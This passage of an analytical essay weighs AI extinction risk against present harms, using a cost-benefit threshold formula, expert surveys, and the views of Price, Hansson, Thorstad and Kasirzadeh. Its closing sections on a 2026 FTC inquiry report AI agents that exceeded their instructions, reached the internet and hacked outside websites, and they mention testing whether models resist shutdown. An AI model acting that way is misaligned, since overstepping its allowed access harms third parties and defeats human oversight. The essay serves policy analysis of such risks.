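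This supports Price's third step, but only when acting on a false alarm would do little harm. If the response to a warning is to study the danger, a false alarm wastes some salaries and computer time. If the response is a worldwide ban, or an agency that inspects every computer, people could die whom AI would have saved, or lose a good deal of freedom. The same evidence may therefore justify the study but not the ban. People who dismiss the danger and people who demand a drastic response both have to justify their positions.

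Nordmann complained that Bostrom had reversed the burden of proof, and he would presumably say the same about Price. But Price asks sceptics to show only that a catastrophe is too improbable to justify a precaution, not that it is impossible. How improbable it must be depends on what the precaution would cost and how well it would work.

### A formula for safeguards

Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that a safeguard would remove, and C the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is worth its cost if

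p × r × L > C

The left side is the loss that the safeguard would prevent on average. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability worth acting on:

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose L is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone alive, and a research programme would remove 10 per cent of the risk. The same money could save 10,000 lives elsewhere, perhaps through vaccination. Then r × L is 800 million lives, and the programme is worth funding if p is above 10,000 / 800,000,000, or 1 in 80,000. Someone who rejected it would have to be extremely confident that AI will not kill everyone. Even at a chance of 1 in 1,000, the programme would save 800,000 lives on average, 80 times as many as the alternative.

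If the programme would remove only one millionth of the risk, r × L is 8,000 lives. That is less than 10,000, so the money would do more good elsewhere even if the disaster were certain. Price's slogan covers p and L but leaves out r. A huge loss can justify precautions against an unlikely disaster, but only if they would remove enough of the risk.

It is very hard to estimate r because nobody knows which methods would keep a superintelligence under control, but the case for research can survive that uncertainty. If the programme had a 1 in 100 chance of removing 10 per cent of the risk, and otherwise achieved nothing, r would average 0.1 per cent. With p at 1 in 100, the programme would still save 80,000 lives on average. But r could also be negative, because a method that made AI systems more obedient might also make them more profitable and so encourage companies to build dangerous ones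 sooner.

The formula also shows why Price's figure from aviation cannot be the threshold for every purpose. If p were 1 in 10 million, even a programme that eliminated the risk would save only 800 lives on average, too few to justify giving up 10,000. A much cheaper programme could still be worth funding.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to absurd results when the numbers are extreme enough. In one thought experiment, a stranger stops you in the street and asks for £10. He has no weapon, but he says he has magical powers and will kill a quadrillion people in another universe if you refuse. You think the chance he is telling the truth is one in a trillion. On average, then, 1,000 people would die if you refused, so it seems you should pay. If you still refuse, he can name a bigger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument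 that the infinite reward of heaven makes it rational to bet on God.

One objection is that people who warn about AI are making the mugger's argument. Price accepts that his principle might prohibit almost anything if people could claim any loss they liked. But he answers that we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and the mugger has none. He adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

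Defenders could also reply that the mugger's argument requires a loss that can grow without limit, whereas extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If p were one in a trillion, the research programme in the example would save less than a thousandth of a life on average, so nobody should fund it.

People who also count everyone who might live in the future cannot give this reply. If extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives, the lowest probability worth acting on falls from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 100 billion. Even the programme that removes a millionth of the risk becomes worth funding if p is above one in a million. Almost any safeguard then beats almost any way of helping people today, and the calculation no longer helps us to choose. Defenders have a stronger argument if they count only people now alive, but they then need probabilities that are not tiny.

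### What experts say about the probability

Some experts give large probabilities that AI will cause human extinction. In September 2026, a leading researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10 per cent and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But these researchers chose to speak out, so surveys are a better guide to expert opinion in general.

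The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel with 339 members from industry, academia and policy. The paper's co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, so the panel is not the work of alarmists alone. In May and June 2026 the institute described two scenarios and asked how likely AI was in each to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results.

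In a larger survey from October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They also cite a 2022 study that included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Median probability |
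|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% |

All of these estimates are hundreds of times higher than 1 in 80,000, or about 0.001 per cent. If they are even roughly right, worrying about AI is nothing like paying the mugger, but there are several reasons to doubt them.

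A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would not necessarily be existential, and estimates of the risk can change enormously with the definition. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In another study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe in that study, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

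Experts also disagree about the risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of experts' answers to one of the 2023 questions ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The models were probably repeating what people had written, since 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

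The wording of a question also affects people's estimates. In the 2023 survey, one group of researchers answered a general question about extinction or disempowerment and gave a median of 5 per cent, while a separate group answered about cases in which people fail to control AI and gave 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a larger difference in a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent, but the median was 1 in 15 million when the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and mentioned examples such as lightning strikes.

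In the invented case, a 5 per cent risk would justify funding the programme if it removed just one part in 40,000 of that risk, but a 1 in 15 million risk would not justify funding it even if it removed all of the risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, replies that someone who meant one in a million would have entered 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This makes it unlikely that respondents who entered 5 per cent meant a tiny number, but it does not show that 5 per cent is accurate.

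Worried people may also be more willing to answer. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers Grace contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI researchers had complained about how the questions were framed and about AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism. Grace points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 per cent. Her defence is fairly strong. By comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 per cent on a similar question among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.

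More fundamentally, AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and no one can check a forecast for 2100 until then. Grace accepts that the figures are rough but argues that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government that decides to rush a technology is also relying on a guess about its dangers. Price similarly notes that Boisjoly had no large statistical trials to draw on. We cannot tell from the surveys whether p is 1 per cent or 10, but they show that many people who know the technology well consider the danger far from negligible, which is enough for Price's purpose.

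In a more recent survey, more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This is evidence of serious concern, but it gives no probability. Someone could want to slow down because they worry about extinction, lost jobs or both.

### When a mere possibility counts

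Someone who distrusts all these probabilities might prefer to decide without them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied how to do this. His *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which draw a conclusion about what to do only from the fact that something might happen. People made many such arguments about nanotechnology. Opponents said that we should not develop it because it could lead to disaster, while enthusiasts said that we must develop it because it could solve many of our problems. Since both outcomes were possible, possibility alone could not settle whether to develop it.

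Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, proposed a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Ask scientists to evaluate them, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply two symmetry tests. One asks whether the action could just as well have the opposite effect, and the other whether it could have a different effect that would justify the opposite decision.
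4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if it involves something new, if its effects might have no limits in space or time, or if it interferes with a complex system.
5. Imagine looking back from each possible future, and choose an action that you could defend in all of them.

The mugger's threat fails the first symmetry test, because he could just as well kill the quadrillion people if you do pay him. An argument for abandoning AI altogether is also hard to defend, because AI might save humanity from a pandemic as well as destroy it, and we would need evidence to decide which possibility deserves more weight. Testing models for dangerous behaviour before release is easier to defend, since it would do little to prevent AI from stopping a pandemic.

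On the fourth step, loss of control is as serious as a possibility can be. A superintelligence would be new, its effects could be worldwide and permanent, and it would interfere with economies and governments that nobody fully understands. But some of Coeckelbergh's concerns are also serious by this measure. If a few companies came to control how people in every country got their information, that would be new too and might be very hard to reverse.

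The last step shows most clearly what Hansson's approach adds to the formula. If every AI system stayed under control and the money spent on preventing a takeover turned out to be wasted, the people who spent it could defend themselves as easily as someone who insured a house that never burned down. If people lost control, having done nothing would be much harder to defend. In a third possible future, AI stays under control, but a government's software wrongly cuts off thousands of families' benefits and nobody notices because all the experts are working on superintelligence. That neglect would also be hard to defend. Hansson applies the same tests to hopes and fears, whereas Jonas wanted leaders to give more weight to predictions of ruin.

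Hansson is also wary of far-fetched scenarios. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* argues that they can be useful for testing general moral principles but are harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can do harm by diverting attention from more urgent issues. This is close to Coeckelbergh's complaint. It is compatible with Hansson's defense of considering extreme outcomes, because he thinks a possibility has to pass the tests before it deserves attention.

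### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, who doubts that AI could improve itself explosively, thinks the case for focusing on humanity's long-term future depends on several claims that lack good evidence. His objections apply to all three terms on the left side of the formula: the size of the loss, the probability of disaster, and the share of the risk that people could remove.

People who count future generations assume that preventing extinction now would secure a very long future. Thorstad points out that this requires a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk of extinction becomes very low. If the risk instead stayed at 20 per cent every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Removing only this century's risk would raise the average to five. With a risk of 50 per cent a century, the average would rise from one to two. Whatever the constant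 risk, making this century perfectly safe adds only one century on average, because the later dangers remain.

A defender might answer that a superintelligence under human control would protect us from most later dangers. That may be true, but it also needs evidence. A simpler answer is to leave future generations out of the calculation. The invented case counts only the 8 billion people alive today, so Thorstad's objection does not affect it.

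Thorstad argues that the main claims about AI disaster were not very plausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for them. Defenders often reply with what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". Instead of giving better evidence, they say that the claim must have at least a modest probability, perhaps 1 in 100, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high. But the 1 in 100 figure needs support too. High stakes can reduce how probable a disaster must be to deserve attention, but they are not evidence that it will happen.

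Still, a weak argument for a claim is not evidence against it, so hearing one should leave us with whatever we believed before. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on how plausible the danger was to begin with. A sceptic can compare the fear of AI to the hundreds of failed predictions of the end of the world, which suggests a very low probability. The probability looks higher if, as a defender might, we compare AI to the cleverer species that spread across the planet and consider what happened to other great apes. Neither comparison is close enough to settle the matter. But to reject the programme in the invented case, a sceptic needs a probability below 1 in 80,000, and it is hard to be that confident about an event that has no close precedent and that many leading researchers fear.

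Thorstad's doubt about whether people can reduce the risk is harder to answer. Even a large risk gives us no reason to fund research that would not reduce it. Grace and colleagues described computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the King Midas problem to some of the researchers they surveyed. Of these, 54 per cent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

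Those answers fit Thorstad's doubt, although they date from 2023, when the most capable systems were much weaker and there was less to study. In the same survey, 70 per cent of respondents said society should give AI safety research higher priority. Respondents could consistently hold both views if they thought the field was neglected but not more valuable than everything else in AI.

### Taking a risk seriously without putting it first

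Price's argument succeeds against people who dismiss the danger without asking how sure they are. Coeckelbergh is not one of them, because he objected only to the priority people give the danger. We can use Price's principle to decide when we may ignore a risk, but not how to divide our attention among the risks we should not ignore. A hospital, for example, needs fire alarms in every ward but still spends most of its budget on treating patients.

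Suppose we apply the formula to successive research programmes, with p at 1 in 1,000 and each programme costing as much as saving 10,000 lives elsewhere. The first removes 10 per cent of the risk and saves 800,000 lives on average, so it is well worth funding. Later programmes achieve less because researchers have already used the best ideas. A programme that removes only 0.1 per cent of the risk saves 8,000 lives on average, so the money would save more lives elsewhere. But if p were 5 per cent, the same programme would save 400,000 lives and be worth funding. Whether Coeckelbergh is right about where most of the effort belongs therefore depends on p and r.

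Anyone who gives such advice must also decide how to measure the losses. Many of the problems on Coeckelbergh's list, such as the loss of privacy or the power of companies over democracy, may kill nobody. A government that counted only deaths would leave these problems out of C, and so underestimate what it gives up by pursuing research on extinction. It would also leave out of L a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody.

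## Must we choose between present harms and catastrophe?

An official can worry about both biased loan decisions and AI-assisted attacks on power grids. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to split the debate into two camps, because the two sets of problems are connected in many ways. Other writers have since suggested ways to deal with both at once, which remove some of the apparent conflict but leave real conflicts over rules, money and surveillance.

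### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that people who call an AI problem near-term or long-term are answering four questions at once:

- How advanced is the AI that causes the problem?
- How far into the future do the effects reach?
- How certain is the problem?
- How extreme could it be?

The table gives plausible answers for four problems.

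| Problem | AI required | Effects last | Certainty | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased lending program | Today's | Years | High | Hardship for people it rejects |
| People stop expecting privacy | Today's | Perhaps generations | Moderate | A less free society |
| An AI-assisted attack on hospitals | Today's or slightly better | Months or years | Moderate | Many deaths |
| Loss of control of a superintelligence | Far beyond today's | Forever | Low | Extinction |

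The loss of privacy fits neither label, because today's technology causes it but the effects could outlast everyone now alive. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly study such lasting effects of current AI, which they think researchers have neglected. Many of the problems Coeckelbergh lists also belong in this category.

Loose labels also lead people to rebut claims their opponents never made. Etzioni, criticizing Bostrom, cited a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom had never said it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether working on the danger now is important and likely to help.

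Häggström advises dropping the label "long-term" because forecasts have shortened. In 2020 the most ambitious analysis put the median date for AI that transforms civilisation about thirty years away, but by 2024 many estimates were below ten years. If he is right about the timing, critics can't assume that present harms are more urgent. People who expect slower progress can still take his advice, since the name for a kind of danger shouldn't depend on a disputed forecast. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term" is no better, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future.

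Clearer words help people see where they disagree, but they don't settle which problems to prioritize. Two people could accept every entry in the table and still disagree about whether to work on the certain problems or the extreme ones.

### Putting every risk on one chart

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend that people who argue about AI use the risk matrix, a business tool that charts risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate human extinction from runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias as extremely likely but lower in overall impact.

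They give the example of a chemical company that uses a lot of carbon. One executive worries about spills, and another worries that the whole business will become impossible to run. A sensible board would plan for both, with effort in proportion to each risk, and coordinate the plans. Planning for a risk need not mean drastic action, because a company can tolerate the risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. So someone could list extinction as a risk and decide to tolerate it for now.

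With the chart, a critic who thinks defenders exaggerate has to say whether they have the likelihood or the impact wrong. But the chart is a poor guide to how much to spend. Many organisations score each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. If bias gets 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, its total is 10, while extinction, with 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, gets only 5. On this scale, the impact score for the end of humanity can be at most five times that of the mildest harm, so the choice of scale settles the argument in advance. A threshold calculation avoids this problem by using actual probabilities and losses, but people dispute those numbers.

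Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse to draw the chart. Emily Bender has said that people who warn about extinction are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect the ideas behind such warnings to eugenics. These critics think that choosing which risks to discuss is itself political, and that putting extinction on the chart gives influence to people who should not have it. Drawing a chart can't resolve that objection, though the chart could include the concentration of power as one of the risks.

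### How present harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Most warnings describe what she calls decisive risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends or cripples humanity. Her second type, accumulative risk, builds up from smaller harms until a further shock causes society to collapse permanently.

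She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. In shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda spread until people can hardly hold a rational public debate.
2. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks.
3. Governments watch their citizens more closely. People censor themselves and stop trusting the authorities.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
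5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out.
6. Countries are too divided to organise a recovery together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The harms could matter more together than apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a society can recover from any shock smaller than 100, and each of the first four developments lowers that limit by 15 per cent. One alone would leave the limit at 85. All four would lower it to 100 × 0.85⁴, or about 52, so the society could not recover from a blackout of size 60. Preventing any one of the four would keep the limit at about 61, and the society would recover. The real decline might be steeper, because the harms can make one another worse. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance.

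If she is right, some present harms are part of existential risk, and the distraction argument is weaker. Protecting elections from disinformation may also make a collapse less likely, so people concerned about existential risk would have a reason to support that work. Defenders could no longer assume that disinformation is minor compared with extinction.

But Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm could help to end civilisation. A program might wrongly refuse benefits to a few thousand families without making the country more fragile, and those families would still deserve help. If officials cared about present harms only as possible causes of collapse, they might neglect the people who suffer most, because those people often have too little power for their troubles to threaten anyone else.

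### Does this stretch the idea of existential risk?

Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", which would rule out a slow decline. This seems too strict. An existential catastrophe is so terrible because it is permanent, however long it takes to arrive.

A better objection is that if disinformation counts as an existential risk, almost anything could. Bad schools and corrupt courts also make a society less able to recover from a shock. One solution is to distinguish a catastrophe from the things that contribute to it, as we distinguish a plane crash from the loose bolt that helped cause it. We could then say that a present harm contributes to existential risk if reducing it would noticeably lower the chance of a permanent collapse. Many present harms would probably fail this test.

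It is also unclear whether the collapse in the story would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the world recovered from the pandemic, and connections can also help with recovery, since a country that still has electricity can send engineers and food to one that doesn't. The story would end in an existential catastrophe only if something prevented recovery for good, such as an engineered disease or a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her idea, in which the harms build up to a disaster that is catastrophic but not existential. That version is easier to believe and would still justify a good deal of prevention.

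Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the real world is complicated and that, with her model, researchers at least know to look for early warning signs. She recommends testing it with computer simulations. Until someone does, we don't know how close any society is to collapse, or which harms bring it closest.

### Where the two concerns conflict

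Rules that apply only to the largest AI models are one source of conflict. California's SB 53 takes this approach to catastrophic risk, which makes sense if the most powerful models are the most likely to escape control. But a tiny program that decides benefit claims can still ruin people's lives. Other rules depend on what people use a system for. Sætra and Danaher describe the European Union's AI law, then a draft, this way, and they doubt the approach is enough because it misses some kinds of risk. For example, a general model could be dangerous before anyone has decided what to use it for.

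A government can adopt rules against both present harms and catastrophe, as California did when it also regulated companion chatbots. But enforcing each rule takes inspectors, and an agency with ten must decide how many to send to the AI laboratories and how many to the benefits office.

Funding raises the same problem on a larger scale, unless warnings about AI enlarge the pool that AI safety and AI ethics share, as Häggström suggests. Suppose ethics gets 60 per cent of a $100 million pool, or $60 million. If warnings then increase the pool to $160 million and the share for ethics falls to 45 per cent, ethics gets $72 million, which is $12 million more than before.

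This may explain part of the dispute over whether ethics has lost out. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethicists complain of an imbalance in resources and that some people on the safety side deny it. In the example, a critic who looked at shares and a defender who looked at dollars would both have correct figures. The critic might still reasonably complain if present harms had grown faster than the budget for dealing with them.

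Some research helps with both problems. Kasirzadeh mentions work on making AI systems understandable. People first wanted this so they could examine systems for social harms, and now they also hope it will help prevent existential ones. She wants researchers to give "equal attention" to decisive risk and to the ways social harms could accumulate. But having two routes to catastrophe doesn't mean each deserves half the effort, just as Coeckelbergh's list of neglected questions didn't show that those questions deserve most of it.

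The hardest conflict is over surveillance and power. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risk should be handled through central control like that over nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and strict rules for developing it. For accumulative risk, she proposes many separate bodies that each monitor one part of society and share their findings, and she would combine the two approaches. But a central authority that monitors computers could become part of the surveillance that weakens society in her own scenario, and whoever controlled that authority would be hard to remove.

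One compromise is to inspect only the few companies and data centres that can train the most advanced models. This would protect most people's privacy for as long as training such models requires enormous computing power. If small businesses could afford to train them, inspectors would have to search many more places, and we would again have to choose between privacy and control.

### Measures that serve both

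People can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, and *Bridging the gap* recommends it for AI policy. A civil liberties group might support independent audits because it fears discrimination, while a group worried about extinction might support them because it fears loss of control. Bristow and colleagues find that the two sides already support many of the same policies, and that both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

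Incident reporting is a good candidate for a policy that addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks. If companies had to tell a public authority whenever a system did something dangerous, a report of leaked medical records would help the patients, and a report of an AI agent that got out of its test environment would warn other laboratories. Researchers now have little evidence of how often control of AI systems fails, and the reports would improve that evidence over time.

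Audits can serve both purposes too, but only if the auditors look for both kinds of problem. They might check a hiring program for bias by comparing how often it rejects equally qualified men and women. To find out whether a model would resist correction, they would have to watch what it does when someone tries to shut it down. The two tests need different experts, but both require a legal right to examine the company's systems and auditors whose income doesn't depend on pleasing the company.

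Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. It works less well as disasters get bigger. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells a product with a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $200 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to $10 billion on prevention. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or compensate. Insurance has the same weakness. Liability can still make companies more careful about small failures that might lead to large ones, but preventing the largest requires rules that apply in advance.

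Some people who support such measures still object to existential-risk framing. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both current and long-term risks seriously. But they think extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective regulation, and they want the debate to concentrate on accountability. Accountability would be a good basis for cooperation as long as it leaves room for research on advanced systems, because we can't hold a company accountable for ignoring a danger that nobody knew how to detect.

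### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An American investigation shows how one law can apply to both kinds of danger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive conduct. It began an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported that companies had recently disclosed cases of AI agents that exceeded their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites.

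On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

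The FTC can examine AI companies' promises about control and privacy without deciding how likely extinction is. If a company tells customers that it keeps its models under control, and one of the models then hacks a website, the commission can ask whether the company deceived its customers. It can ask the same about a promise to keep conversations private. A single incident may raise both questions. An agent that broke into a hospital's website could expose patients' records, and its behaviour could also help researchers understand how a more capable system might escape control.

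But consumer law has gaps. If a company promises little about safety, the FTC has fewer claims to challenge as deceptive, although the company's conduct might still be unfair. Some of the hacking involved unreleased models. A company that used a dangerous model only for its own research would have no customers to deceive, even though loss of control might begin during that research.

The inquiry could also make companies less open. The public knows about many of the incidents because companies disclosed them, and a company that expects a subpoena has a reason to disclose less next time. A legal duty to report would leave it less choice. In early October the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the problem. The inquiry could discourage outside testers too. Capelouto and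 Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, listed METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, among the subjects of the investigation. Fewer organisations will want to test models if doing so exposes them to large legal bills.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors that day, and it said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) said the focus on Anthropic seemed to confirm the company's warning that the government would keep singling it out. Companies often complain about their regulators, so the warning is weak evidence of unfair treatment. But a government that used safety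 investigations to punish companies it disliked would be abusing its power to protect people. The FTC could reduce suspicion that it is doing this by asking every company with similar incidents the same questions.
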